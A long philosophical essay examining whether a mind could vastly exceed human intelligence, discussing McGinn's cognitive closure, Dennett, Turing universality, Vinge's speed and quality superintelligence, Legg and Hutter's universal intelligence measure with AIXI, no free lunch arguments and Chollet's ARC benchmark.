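Closure doesn't depend on how intelligent a mind is overall. McGinn thinks that even a large increase in general intelligence wouldn't help our descendants grasp P if they still formed their concepts through perception and introspection. He also suspects that the explanation of consciousness is fairly simple. So a mind could exceed us at every task we can name and still be closed to P, and a mind that couldn't learn arithmetic could grasp P easily. A higher mind would therefore have to grasp everything we can, or nearly everything, as well as something we can't. The second condition isn't enough by itself, because a bat would meet it if, as we presume, it knows what sonar is like. Nagel's example meets both conditions, because ordinary adults understand what the nine-year-olds understand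 and a great deal more.

McGinn distinguishes *relative* closure, where some other possible mind could solve a problem, from *absolute* closure, where none could. Elementary arithmetic, for example, is closed to armadillos but not to us. He leaves open which kind applies to the problem of consciousness. A mind that could solve it might have to think about brains and experiences the way we think about numbers, without relying on perception or introspection. If no such mind is possible, the example of consciousness does not help explain how a higher mind could exceed us.

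### Dennett's reply

*The Brain and its Boundaries* (Dennett 1991), a review of McGinn's book on consciousness, accepts that some phenomena may be permanently beyond human understanding. But Dennett thinks comparing us with monkeys is misleading. A monkey understands neither the questions about electrons nor the answers, so it isn't baffled by the questions. We do understand questions about consciousness, because we have language. He adds that Chomsky and Fodor themselves celebrate our ability to understand infinitely many sentences. If we can understand all of those, he asks, why not the ones that best express the solutions to these problems?

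The words we can learn combine into infinitely many sentences, but there may be no sentence among them that expresses the explanation we want, just as there are infinitely many even numbers and 7 isn't one of them. A grammatical sentence may also be too long for anyone to understand.

Dennett's other point, that people don't do all their thinking in their heads, is harder to answer. He doubts that anyone could grasp even long division without paper or a blackboard, and computers have since extended our thinking much further. It would therefore be a mistake to infer our limits from the brain alone.

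He challenges McGinn to produce a real creature that definitely understands a question but could never understand the answer. Edward's chess-playing child fits the description but is imaginary. Some real people come close to fitting it. Millions can understand Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *x*^*n* + *y*^*n* = *z*^*n* when *n* is greater than 2, but very few can follow Andrew Wiles's proof. Many of the rest probably never could, though it is hard to be sure about any one of them. So understanding a question doesn't guarantee being able to understand its answer. But other humans do understand the proof, so this isn't evidence that anything is beyond our whole species.

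Even if Dennett is right that we could understand the answer to any question we can understand, there might be questions that we can't ask. In a post for Oxford University Press, Hofweber (2017) gives the example of a squirrel, which can't represent the fact that Greece has an economic crisis. The squirrel doesn't know that there is anything to be puzzled about, and gods or aliens might see us as we see the squirrel. In that case, even with language, we wouldn't notice that any questions were missing, and nobody could cite one as evidence that such questions exist.

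### Referring to a thought without understanding it

We can refer to something without understanding it, so we can refer to a thought that no human could think even if we can't give an example of one. The chess-playing child can use the words "the reason she resigned" to refer to a particular sequence of moves that the child can't follow. McGinn uses "P" for whatever property of the brain explains consciousness, and if he is right, he is referring to a property that he will never grasp.

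Hofweber makes a similar point about facts. An object about which nothing could truly be said would be paradoxical, because we could at least truly say that about it. An ineffable fact avoids this paradox because, although we can't state it, we may be able to say true things about it, including that we can't state it.

Understanding a higher mind's thoughts would require having its concepts. But the claim that it has thoughts we could never think requires only our own concepts of a mind, a thought and an inability to learn, which we already apply to children and chimpanzees. Even when we can't understand the thoughts, the claim is determinate if its terms refer successfully and there is a fact about whether the mind has such thoughts and whether any human could come to share them.

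"Could" is still imprecise. A thought may be beyond an unaided person but within reach of a research team with computers and a thousand years. Implants that greatly improved our brains might also bring it within reach, but then we would no longer be "us" in Nagel's sense. The claim that no human could think a thought changes depending on which of these we allow, but each version may be determinate.

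Filcheva (2017), in *The Ineffable and Its Many Manifestations*, argues that we shouldn't describe what might be beyond us in terms of *facts* or *truths*. Hofweber's arguments for ineffable truths assume, roughly, that phrases such as "the fact that snow is white" refer to things that are independent of our language, but he goes on to question this assumption. If it is false, he thinks the likely result is a form of idealism on which no truths are ineffable for us. The claim that a higher mind could know truths we could never think would then be false, but it would still have a meaning, since a meaningless claim can't be false.

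This reading still leaves "vastly" undefined. After the game, the child has good reason to believe that the players understand something the child can't. But without understanding it, the child can't judge whether it is a profound idea about chess or a routine calculation slightly too long for the child to follow.

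## Speed, quality and the claim that human thought is universal

The chess-playing child could check all 27,000 lines with a notebook and enough time. Perhaps everything a higher mind could do is like that checkmate, too long to follow in our heads but something anyone could work out with enough paper and time. Computer science provides an argument for this view, because a person with pen and paper can carry out the same computations as any computer.

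### The universality argument

In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape by following simple rules. He showed that one such machine could imitate all the others, if its tape began with a description of the machine it had to imitate. A computer that can carry out any computation in this way, given enough time and memory, is a *universal machine*. A laptop is universal apart from its limited memory, and so is a person with a pencil, a list of rules and an endless supply of paper. This suggests an argument about minds:

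1. Everything that a mind does is a computation.
2. A person with enough time and paper can carry out any computation.
3. Therefore no mind can do anything that a person couldn't do with enough time and paper.

If human thought is universal, a mind more intelligent than ours might be faster or have a larger memory, but it couldn't differ from ours in any deeper way.

People disagree about the first premise. Hutter assumes that a powerful enough computer could simulate everything in nature, including human minds, though he says his conclusions seldom depend on this. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose doubts that computation can account for consciousness. But a mind that runs on an ordinary computer satisfies the premise regardless, at least in its behaviour, and most of the higher minds people discuss would run on one.

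The second premise is well established. Dennett (1987), in *Fast Thinking*, illustrates the idea with Edwin Abbott's novel *Flatland*, whose characters live in two dimensions. A critic objected that they couldn't have brains, because on a flat surface you can't connect each of five things to all the others without two wires crossing. Dennett replies that signals could take turns at the crossings, like cars at traffic lights. A flat brain could then do whatever an ordinary brain does, but more slowly. Similarly, a computer that does one thing at a time can imitate a brain that does billions of things at once.

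The loss of speed can be enormous. Dennett reports an estimate by the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski that the brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, and Hutter cites estimates of 10^15 to 10^16. At one step a second, a person would need about 32 million years to reproduce one second of a machine that does 10^15 steps a second. In 80 years without sleep, the person would reproduce about 2.5 millionths of a second. Even at one mistake in every million steps, they would make a billion mistakes in reproducing the full second.

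Universality is also surprisingly easy to achieve. Matthew Cook proved that a simple rule for colouring rows of squares black or white can carry out any computation if the first row has the right pattern. Each new row is drawn beneath the last. A new square is white if the three nearest squares above it match, or if only the left one is black. Otherwise, it is black. A patient four-year-old, and perhaps a trained chimpanzee, could follow this rule.

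If universality meant that no mind could exceed ours in any deep way, it would also mean that no mind could exceed a four-year-old's in any deep way, and perhaps not a chimpanzee's either. So anyone who thinks universality makes humans superior to chimpanzees, and also means that no mind could be deeply superior to a human one, must mean more by it than the ability to carry out computations.

### Carrying out steps and understanding them

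People can carry out any computation because doing so requires no understanding. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis*, an *effective method* is one that a person could carry out with paper and pencil and demands "no insight, intuition, or ingenuity". A procedure with a step that requires insight doesn't count as an effective method until someone replaces that step with simpler ones.

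The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes several cases of people carrying out a procedure without understanding what it does. In 1948 Turing wrote about a "paper machine" for chess, written instructions that someone could follow without knowing how to play or that the symbols stood for moves. In a 1961 story by Anatoly Dneprov, 1,400 mathematics students fill a stadium and spend four hours doing small calculations and passing the results to their neighbours. The next day they learn that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian.

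The man in Searle's Chinese room is in the same position as these students. Some of Searle's critics think that running the program creates a separate mind that understands Chinese, although neither the man nor the whole system does. David Cole, who holds this view, points out that if someone asks in Chinese "How tall are you?", the answer won't be the man's height. It will depend on the program, as will any opinions and memories that come up.

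Suppose you carried out a superintelligence's program by hand, and after a very long time the symbols you had written described a cure for Alzheimer's disease. Searle's view implies that the process involved no understanding, while his critics would say that the superintelligence or the whole system understood the cure and you were part of the hardware. Either way, you might understand the cure no better than the students understood Portuguese.

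The claim that a person could do whatever a higher mind does is therefore ambiguous. If it means that a person could carry out the same steps, it is true of any computational mind, but it doesn't follow that a person could think of the cure or understand why it works.

### Deutsch's universal explainers

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues for the stronger claim that people are *universal explainers*, able in principle to understand anything that has an explanation. He guesses that every AI would be a universal explainer too, and therefore a person.

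Deutsch is responding to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who suggested that some aspects of reality may be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. If Rees means that our brains are too slow or have too little memory, Deutsch thinks computers can help us, as pencil and paper have for centuries. If Rees means that we lack some other quality that no machine could supply, Deutsch thinks he is claiming that the world can't be explained, which Deutsch regards as equivalent to believing in the supernatural.

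Deutsch's reply to the second interpretation overlooks that something can have an ordinary explanation that only some minds can understand. The Moon's gravity explains the tides, for example, but crabs can't understand that explanation. His comparison with Persephone is also unfair in some cases. The engineers whose machine predicted every major earthquake couldn't follow its explanation, but they would have much better evidence for it than the Greeks had for Persephone.

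His reply to the first interpretation is stronger, because people can often make difficult ideas easier. Multiplying with Roman numerals is laborious, but most ten-year-olds can multiply with Arabic ones. An experienced chess player sees a familiar pattern where a beginner sees a dozen separate pieces. If we could always find a notation or concept that made an explanation short enough, our limited memories wouldn't matter.

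There is no guarantee that we can. According to the four colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with a computer that checked more than a thousand cases, and for decades afterwards every known proof needed a computer. Mathematicians understand the strategy of the proof, but nobody can keep all the cases in mind at once. Deutsch could call this understanding with a computer's help, but someone else might say that we know the theorem is true without fully understanding why.

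Defenders of universality sometimes claim that anyone could learn even a theorem by Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, with enough time and expert help. When critics point out that many people never manage to learn quantum physics, defenders reply that a broken laptop doesn't show that computers aren't universal. That reply is reasonable if the critics' examples are people with brain damage. But most people who can't learn quantum physics have nothing wrong with them, so defenders have to say that these people only need more time.

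But more time doesn't always help, because people forget. Suppose a theory consists of 5,000 connected ideas, and each week a student learns 10 of them but forgets 1 per cent of those she knows. Her knowledge will level off at about 1,000 ideas, because at that point she forgets 10 a week. She could write everything down, but she would still have to relearn old ideas from her notes while forgetting others. If understanding the theory requires knowing all 5,000 ideas at once, she will never understand it. Someone who learned at the same rate but forgot only 0.1 per cent a week could understand it in about 13 years.

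In this example, two people differ in what they can ever understand because they differ in how much memory they have. Deutsch could reply that better concepts might reduce the theory to 500 ideas. Every theory we know may be reducible in this way, but we can't infer that every possible theory is.

### Faster minds

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge calls a human-like mind that merely runs faster "weakly superhuman". Even this could be a large advantage. Vinge imagines a person confined at home by jailers who think a million times more slowly. Ten years of the prisoner's thought would take about five minutes of the jailers' time. Vinge thinks that over a period of years the prisoner could come up with helpful advice that would also free the prisoner.

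A *strongly superhuman* mind would be more than a faster version of ours. To illustrate, Vinge imagines running a dog's mind at very high speed and asks whether "a thousand years of doggy living" would add up to any human insight. At a million times normal speed, the thousand years would take about nine hours. The dog might learn a great deal about its surroundings, but there is no reason to think it would discover algebra. Vinge adds that rewiring the dog's mind first might change the result.

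A fast human mind might do better than a fast dog because it could study itself and design a more intelligent successor. *Superintelligence 5* reports that Bostrom distinguishes a superintelligence's *direct reach* from its *indirect reach*. Speed, collective and quality superintelligences would differ in direct reach because they would be good at different tasks, but they would have the same indirect reach because each could eventually create the others.

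What a mind can achieve through others it teaches or builds, its indirect reach, is a poor measure of its own intelligence. Leopold Mozart taught his son Wolfgang music, but that doesn't mean Leopold could have composed *The Magic Flute*. Similarly, if humans can match a superintelligence only by building one, they are less intelligent than it is.

Philosophers disagree about whether speed is part of intelligence. Dennett says it is "of the essence", because a creature that can't work out what is happening in time to respond isn't intelligent in practice. He imagines two machines running the same program, one a million times faster than the other. Both compute the same thing, but only the fast one can guide a body through the world, so we might reasonably say that it has a mind and the slow one doesn't. The speed that matters is relative to the surroundings, so if everything else slowed down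 a hundredfold, a mind could slow down as much without losing anything.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin disagrees that extreme slowness prevents thinking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he also objects that Searle's argument is about understanding, not thinking quickly. If we met aliens who processed information a thousand times faster than we do, we would learn nothing about whether we understand our own languages. Dennett and Maudlin could both be right, since a mind can understand a warning and still be too slow to act on it.

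### Hutter's thought experiments

Hutter asks what would happen if only some parts of a simulated world ran faster:

| What speeds up | What changes for the mind |
|---|---|
| The mind and its world | Nothing inside the simulation |
| Only the mind | It has more time to think, but less new information for each thought |
| Only the world | It gets more information for each decision, but has less time to think |

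In the first case, a mind that could see out of the simulation would think people outside were slowing down, but not that they were becoming less intelligent. People outside might record events in the simulation and replay them in slow motion. As the simulation got faster, they would fall further behind, until their equipment could no longer record it in enough detail and they might see only noise. So neither side would necessarily observe an increase in intelligence.

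When only the mind speeds up, it can think more carefully, and Hutter expects it to make better decisions. But he suggests that thinking longer about limited information may help only up to a point. A detective with two clues might benefit from a second week of thinking but gain little from a second century. Speeding up the world has a different limit, because a mind with time to read only one page can't use all the information in a library.

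Hutter also asks whether one program is more intelligent than another if both always give the same answers but one is faster. If faster hardware doesn't make a mind more intelligent, he suggests, the same might be true of a more efficient program. The philosopher Ned Block described an extreme example, a machine that holds a conversation by looking up replies its designers stored in advance. It might answer faster than any human, but Block didn't consider it intelligent. Nobody could build one for long conversations. With only 26 letters and a space, there are about 10^143 possible 100-character messages, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

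In practice, a faster program often gives different answers, because it can compute more before a deadline. A chess program with ten minutes for a move usually plays better than the same program with one second. Hutter concludes that it is hard to draw a clear line between speed and intelligence.

### Whether quality reduces to speed

Suppose you want to put a billion names in alphabetical order. You could look through the whole list for the first name, then through the rest for the second, and so on. For *n* names, this takes about *n*^2 steps, which is 10^18 for a billion names. A faster method is to divide the list in half repeatedly until each part contains one name, then merge the parts in order. This takes about *n* log *n* steps, where log *n* is the number of times you have to halve *n* to reach one. For a billion names, log *n* is about 30, so this takes about 3 × 10^10 steps.

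At a billion steps a second, a computer would need about 32 years for the first method and 30 seconds for the second. To someone who saw only the finished lists, a computer using the second method would seem to run about 30 million times faster, so a difference in quality can look exactly like a difference in speed.

However, the size of the apparent speed-up depends on the length of the list:

| Names | Steps with the first method | Steps with the better method | Apparent speed-up |
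|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10^6 | 10^4 | 100 times |
| 1 million | 10^12 | 2 × 10^7 | 50,000 times |
| 1 billion | 10^18 | 3 × 10^10 | 33 million times |
| 1 trillion | 10^24 | 4 × 10^13 | 25 billion times |

If the first method actually ran on a computer 33 million times faster, the two computers would take about the same time to sort a billion names. The faster computer would finish far sooner with a thousand names, but with a trillion it would take about 750 times as long as the other. No fixed increase in speed is therefore equivalent to having the better method, and an observer could tell which computer had the better method by timing both on lists of different lengths.

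Speed helps even less with some other problems. Suppose a chess position usually allows about 30 moves, and a program checks every possibility. Looking ahead one more move, whether its own or its opponent's, takes 30 times as long. A computer a million times faster could look only about four moves further in the same time. A good player can do much better by recognising which moves aren't worth considering.

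Universality ignores differences in speed, since a slow method and a fast one can both finish the job eventually. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, argues that how efficiently something can be computed matters to philosophy, not just whether it can be computed. Comparisons between minds support his argument. If one mind can solve a problem in an afternoon and another would need longer than the age of the universe, it is misleading to say they have the same abilities.

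Using a better method doesn't necessarily require more intelligence. A schoolchild can learn to sort by merging, and a computer can run the program without understanding it. The intelligence lies mainly in discovering such methods. This too could be described as a matter of speed, because a machine could in theory discover the method by testing every possible short program. A mind that finds the method through one good idea avoids that enormous search, but how much searching it avoids will vary from problem to problem. Quality may therefore always appear as speed on a given task, but no single number measures how much faster a better mind is.

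### Ceilings on ability

In some tasks, greater intelligence stops helping beyond a certain point. A superintelligence couldn't play noughts and crosses any better than a careful adult. Draughts, or checkers, is much harder to play perfectly, but in 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues announced that they had solved it. Their program can always get at least a draw from the starting position, however intelligent its opponent is.

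Hutter points out that once minds have reached such a ceiling, they can differ only in speed and in how much information they have. If intelligence in general had a ceiling and humans were fairly close to it, people might be able to understand a simulated society by watching it in slow motion. He thinks humans are unlikely to be that close.

A ceiling can also be too high for any real mind to reach. Hutter thinks there might just be enough matter in the universe to build a perfect chess player, but he doubts there is enough for Go. He adds that one could easily invent a game too hard even for a computer made from all the matter we could ever reach. No real player could play such games perfectly, so there is always room for one to play better than another.

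Miles argues for a different kind of ceiling in *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets*. He thinks that once a species has language and large societies, natural selection stops making it more intelligent, so intelligent aliens would have an average IQ of about 100. That number is meaningless for aliens, since IQ ranks people only against other people. Even if he is right about natural selection, his argument limits only what evolution can produce, not what engineers could build.

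### Better equipment or better minds

One can accept that machines will far outperform us and still object to the word "superintelligence", on the grounds that only their equipment would be "super". On this view, a machine might think faster than we do, remember more and share what it learns with a thousand copies of itself, but it would still be doing the same kind of thinking as we do, just as a crane can lift more than a person but is still lifting.

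The objection is right about some machines. A pocket calculator is better at arithmetic than any human, but nobody thinks it is more intelligent than we are. But being made of familiar operations doesn't limit how good a mind can be. Both ways of sorting names involve comparing two names and moving them, yet one is 33 million times more efficient on a long list. If all computations are combinations of a few simple steps, as the universality argument assumes, then the important differences between minds must lie in how they combine those steps.

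The distinction between intelligence and equipment is also unclear. Human and chimpanzee brains are both made of neurons, and ours are larger. If a larger memory and more neurons count as equipment, humans may just be apes with better equipment. We would still be more intelligent than chimpanzees, which would show that better equipment can make a mind more intelligent.

Whether humans have reached the last new kind of thinking, so that machines can only do more of the same, depends on how one counts kinds of thinking. A list with broad entries such as "finding a new interpretation" may include everything a higher mind could do, but it may also include much of what chimpanzees do. A more detailed list could always be missing something. Failing to think of another entry is weak evidence that there isn't one, particularly if one would need the missing ability to think of it.

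A related objection is that if nobody else could ever follow a mathematician's proof, the mathematician has failed to communicate rather than produced a superior proof. But a proof can be correct even if its author can't explain it to us, and software such as Lean may be able to check it. A failure to explain something may be the fault of the teacher or the student, so it doesn't show which mind is more intelligent.

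### What universality rules out

If all minds are computational, universality does rule out some kinds of higher mind. Turing proved in 1936 that no machine can work out, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run for ever. A superintelligence couldn't do this either, and a person with unlimited time and paper could in principle carry out any of its computations by hand. Anyone who imagines a higher mind with powers beyond all computation would have to reject the premise that all minds are computational.

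These limits apply equally to a child and to the best mathematician alive, so they can't be what makes one mind more intelligent than another. Assuming unlimited time and paper removes all the differences between minds that matter in practice, such as how well they find good methods, how much they can keep in mind at once and how quickly they respond.

Real problems usually have deadlines. Suppose a new virus will kill millions of people within a year, and a machine designs a vaccine in a day. If humans could have designed one in two years, the machine's advantage is mainly speed. If they would have needed a million years of trial and error, it is reasonable to call the machine better at biology, even though each step of its reasoning was a simple calculation. In cases between these, there may be no fact about whether the machine is merely faster or also better. But researchers could still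 measure how long humans and the machine take to design vaccines of varying difficulty, to find out whether the machine's lead stays the same or grows as the problems get harder.

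## A mathematical definition of general intelligence

Timing humans and a machine as they develop vaccines of varying difficulty would compare them on only one kind of problem. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) proposed a measure that covers every problem a computer could set. They collected informal definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers, summarized them as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and translated each part of that phrase into mathematics. This measure underlies Universal AI, the theoretical limit that Genewein and colleagues describe.

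### How the measure works

An *agent* is anything that chooses actions, and an *environment* is anything that responds to them with observations and rewards. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, someone tosses two 50-cent coins and the agent guesses how many will land heads. A correct guess wins both coins. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is to always guess one head, which wins half the time. If each coin lands heads nine times in ten, guessing two heads wins 81 per cent of the time, and an intelligent agent would notice this and switch.

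The measure adds up an agent's results in all environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, and the sum covers every environment μ that a computer program could simulate. *V*(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ. Legg and Hutter include only environments whose rewards add up to at most 1, so no environment can dominate the sum by giving larger rewards.

*K*(μ), the *Kolmogorov complexity* of the environment, is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. A trillion zeros have low complexity because a very short program can print them, whereas a trillion random digits almost certainly require a program about as long as the digits themselves. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so an environment with a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit program.

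There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because they think intelligence includes a preference for simple explanations. For example, most people who are asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. The formula 2*k*^4 − 20*k*^3 + 70*k*^2 − 98*k* + 48 also produces those four numbers, but it gives 58 as the fifth.

A preference for simple explanations can go wrong in a particular case. Suppose a stranger lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and hands it over if you say yes. After twelve notes, the intelligent answer is yes again, even if this stranger shoots anyone who says yes to the thirteenth. Specifying the shooting normally makes the program for this game longer, so the game will count for less than the same game without the shooting.

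Legg and Hutter show that the measure ranks some simple agents as one would expect. An agent that remembers which actions have brought rewards scores higher than one that acts at random, and higher than Deep Blue, which can only play chess. An agent that plans two steps ahead scores higher still. In one environment, an agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward, or climb for no reward and then slide down for a larger one. Climbing and sliding earn about five times as much as resting for two turns, but an agent that considers only the next reward stays at the bottom.

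### AIXI and the human score

The agent with the highest possible score is *AIXI*, which Hutter defined in 2000. Before each action, AIXI considers every program that could have produced what it has observed so far, and gives shorter programs more weight. It then works out what would happen under each program for every possible course of action, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. No computer could run AIXI. An ordinary program can get as close to its score as anyone likes by storing a long enough list of AIXI's moves, but nobody has a way to work out what should be in the list.

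The measure gives every agent a number, so for any two agents, either one scores higher or they tie. A machine exceeds human intelligence if it scores higher than humans do. This definition doesn't use humans as the standard of intelligence, because they are scored like any other agent. Every possible score is below 1, because some environments give no reward whatever the agent does. So if the best human scored more than half the maximum, no agent could score twice as high.

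Nobody knows how well people would score. Legg and Hutter expect a human to do well in extremely simple environments, but they also note that much of the brain is specialised for human senses, and that some learning programs might compare well with us. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel, in a 2017 essay now on his site The Intrinsic Perspective, thinks that even Einstein would score fairly low. He says people are bad at most possible problems, such as finding the two pixels on a screen that have the same colour. If he is right, a machine might score far higher than Einstein without being able to do physics.

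### The choice of programming language

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. For example, a program that plays chess is very short in a language with a built-in command for playing chess. Legg and Hutter therefore have to choose a *reference machine*, a universal machine whose programs they measure, which in effect means choosing a language.

The choice can change which of two agents is more intelligent. Suppose that there are only three environments, and that agents A and B earn these rewards in them:

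| Environment | A's reward | B's reward | *K* in language 1 | *K* in language 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Second | 0.2 | 0.9 | 3 | 4 |
| Third | 0.1 | 0.9 | 5 | 5 |

In language 1, the weights are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32, and B scores higher, 0.266 to 0.253. In language 2, the weights are 1/2, 1/16 and 1/32, and A scores higher, 0.466 to 0.334. The agents are the same in both languages, and no program's length differs by more than one bit.

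Legg and Hutter admit that the ranking of agents can depend on the reference machine, but they expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines. One universal machine can run another's programs by using a translator of fixed length, which limits the change because switching machines can't lengthen any program by more than the length of the translator. But a translator of only 100 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of up to 2^100, or about 10^30.

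A bad choice of machine does limited harm when the task is to predict a sequence of digits. The predictor makes some extra mistakes, but it sees the correct digit after every guess, so it eventually recovers. An agent, however, sees only the results of the actions it takes. If it starts out convinced that something terrible is behind a door, it may never open the door and find out that the room is safe.

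*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how much the choice of reference machine can affect an agent's score. Suppose AIXI, built with some ordinary machine, begins by going left. Imagine an environment in which going left means no reward ever again and going right means full reward forever. Some reference machine gives this environment 99 per cent of the total weight. Measured with that machine, AIXI scores at most 0.01, and every agent that begins by going right scores at least 0.99.

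They also prove that for any agent a computer could run, even one that does nothing, some reference machine gives it a score arbitrarily close to the maximum. A bad reference machine can also make AIXI behave stupidly. AIXI may start out so certain that breaking some rule leads to permanently low reward that it follows the rule forever, as long as the rule brings a little reward. If the rule predicts binary digits and gets only one in three right, AIXI does worse than random guessing. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

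Leike and Hutter call the machines in these proofs unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory way to exclude them. Markus Müller tried to find the most natural machines by calculating how easily each universal machine can simulate the others, but the probabilities he needed don't exist. Allowing only machines with short translators to and from some ordinary machine would still let in some of the bad ones. A machine that makes AIXI follow a rule whenever the rule yields more than 0.001 in reward can run an ordinary machine's programs with only ten extra bits, and the translator in the other direction is also short if the rule is simple. Someone would also have to choose the ordinary machine, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) mentions choosing the universal machine with the fewest states, but a machine with fewer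 states may need more symbols, and it is unclear which matters more.

Another repair is to drop the score and require only that an agent eventually do as well as possible. Tor Lattimore designed an agent, BayesExp, whose average performance approaches the best possible in every computable environment, whatever the reference machine. To achieve this, it has to try actions that it has good reason to think are extremely harmful or dangerous. An agent can also meet the standard by walking into a trap where its actions make no difference, because it is then doing as well as any agent could in the trap. And since the standard concerns only the very long run, we can't use it to determine which of two minds would do better over a century.

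*Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) treats Legg and Hutter's measure as one of a family of measures that weight environments differently, and still calls the choice of machine "highly nontrivial". As with weights for human abilities, the order of two agents is therefore determinate only if it is the same for every reasonable choice of machine.

### No free lunch

Leike and Hutter prove that no agent dominates any other when every computable environment counts. Dominance therefore doesn't provide a way to rank agents without choosing a machine, even though it needs no weights. If two agents ever act differently, some environment rewards the first agent's action forever and punishes the second's. Even AIXI doesn't dominate an agent that does nothing, because some environments reward doing nothing and punish everything else.

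In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready proved related results, known as the *no free lunch* theorems, about methods of searching for good solutions. Averaged equally over all possible problems, no method does better than any other. For example, suppose you see the first two digits of a three-digit binary sequence and have to predict the third. If you always repeat the second digit, you will be right for four of the eight possible sequences, the same number as if you always predict the opposite digit. Every other method does equally well, because 0 and 1 come equally often after each opening pair.

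The tie disappears if some sequences are more common than others. Suppose 000 and 111 each occur 30 per cent of the time, and the other six sequences share the remaining 40 per cent equally. Repeating the second digit is then right about 73 per cent of the time, and predicting the opposite is right about 27 per cent of the time. Legg and Hutter reply to critics that the theorems don't apply to their measure, because it doesn't weight all environments equally. This is correct, but it means that any definition on which some minds are more intelligent than others has to weight some environments more heavily than others.

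We have a reason to give more weight to worlds with patterns, because our own world has them. A cup usually stays where you left it, and the same physical laws hold in London and on Mars. If every event were equally likely whatever had happened before, learning would be useless and a brain would waste energy. So it is reasonable to call one mind more intelligent than another because it does better in worlds with patterns. However, countless different weightings favour patterns, and what our world is like doesn't determine which to use. We could count only our own world, but we would then have to decide how much weight to give each goal a mind might pursue in it.

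Hoel uses the idea of no free lunch to argue that a superintelligence is impossible. He concedes that the no free lunch theorems ignore how likely each problem is, so he relies on a broader principle that getting better at some things makes a mind worse at others. He imagines an organism that resists heat better than bacteria from deep-sea vents, is hardier than a tardigrade and hunts better than a pack of orcas. We can describe such an organism, but nobody could make one. Similarly, Hoel thinks no single brain or network could play perfect Go and also tell a funny story, bluff at poker and factor enormous numbers.

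The comparison sets the standard too high. Hoel's organism has to beat the best species in every environment, while Bostrom's superintelligence only has to beat humans, and only in virtually all the domains that interest us. It could play Go much better than any person and still lose to a program that does nothing else. A reader who commented on the essay adds that the theorems don't prevent humans from being better than lizards at a huge variety of problems. Even if the theorems, or Kelly's maxim that nothing can be optimal in every dimension, limit all minds, that limit needn't be close to the human level.

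Hoel's evidence included a study in which no program did well across a range of computer games. In a later note he accepts that single systems now do well at many tasks, and he expects AI with general abilities equivalent to ours in his lifetime. He still thinks a true superintelligence is impossible, but he grants that one can be defined, so his argument is about whether one could exist rather than whether the term has a meaning.

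### Efficiency in learning new skills

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, defined intelligence differently in his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, as efficiency in acquiring new skills. He argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence because it can come from knowledge that designers built in or from extensive practice. OpenAI Five, a program that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019, had practised for the equivalent of about 45,000 years. Under Chollet's definition, if two systems reach the same level of skill, the more intelligent one is whichever started with less relevant knowledge and needed less experience. A system gets more credit if the new task is very different from anything it has met before.

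Fast learners also score higher on Legg and Hutter's measure, since a slow learner misses rewards while it is learning. But an agent loses no points for built-in knowledge, and its score doesn't depend on how much computing it uses. Legg and Hutter defend leaving out computing with the example of a rat that can learn and solve problems as well as a human. They argue that we wouldn't call the rat more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller.

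The two approaches can give different answers about whether a machine is more intelligent than humans. A machine that outperforms every expert at a thousand jobs but needs a million examples to learn each new one might, on Chollet's definition, be less intelligent than a child who learns a new card game in ten minutes.

Chollet accepts that no mind can be good at all possible tasks. He recommends comparing machines with humans on the kinds of tasks humans can learn, which makes humans part of the standard again. His exact formula also uses the lengths of programs, so it still depends on the choice of a reference machine.

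To make the idea testable, he designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then applies it to a new grid. The puzzles are supposed to require only knowledge that young children have, such as how to count and that objects don't vanish for no reason. In December 2024, a version of OpenAI's o3 model solved about 76 per cent of a hidden set of puzzles. With roughly 172 times as much computing, it solved about 88 per cent. The ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the tests, has since reported the cost per puzzle alongside the score. The third version of ARC uses small games without instructions, and compares how many actions a system takes with how many people take.

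Learning efficiency is easier to measure than performance in all possible environments, and a claim such as "it needs a hundredth of the practice that we do" is fairly definite. But simple tasks leave little room for a vast lead. If a person can work out a rule from three examples, another mind can use at most three fewer. The lead could be much larger for a skill such as surgery, which takes people years to learn.

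### Undecidable does not mean indeterminate

Nobody can compute a score on Legg and Hutter's measure exactly. To confirm that a program is the shortest one for an environment, you would have to know what every shorter program does, including whether it ever stops. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) therefore calls the measure unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. Researchers can instead estimate a score by testing an agent on a large random sample of environments. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) suggests giving more weight to environments that a computer can simulate quickly, which makes the calculation possible but can change how agents rank.

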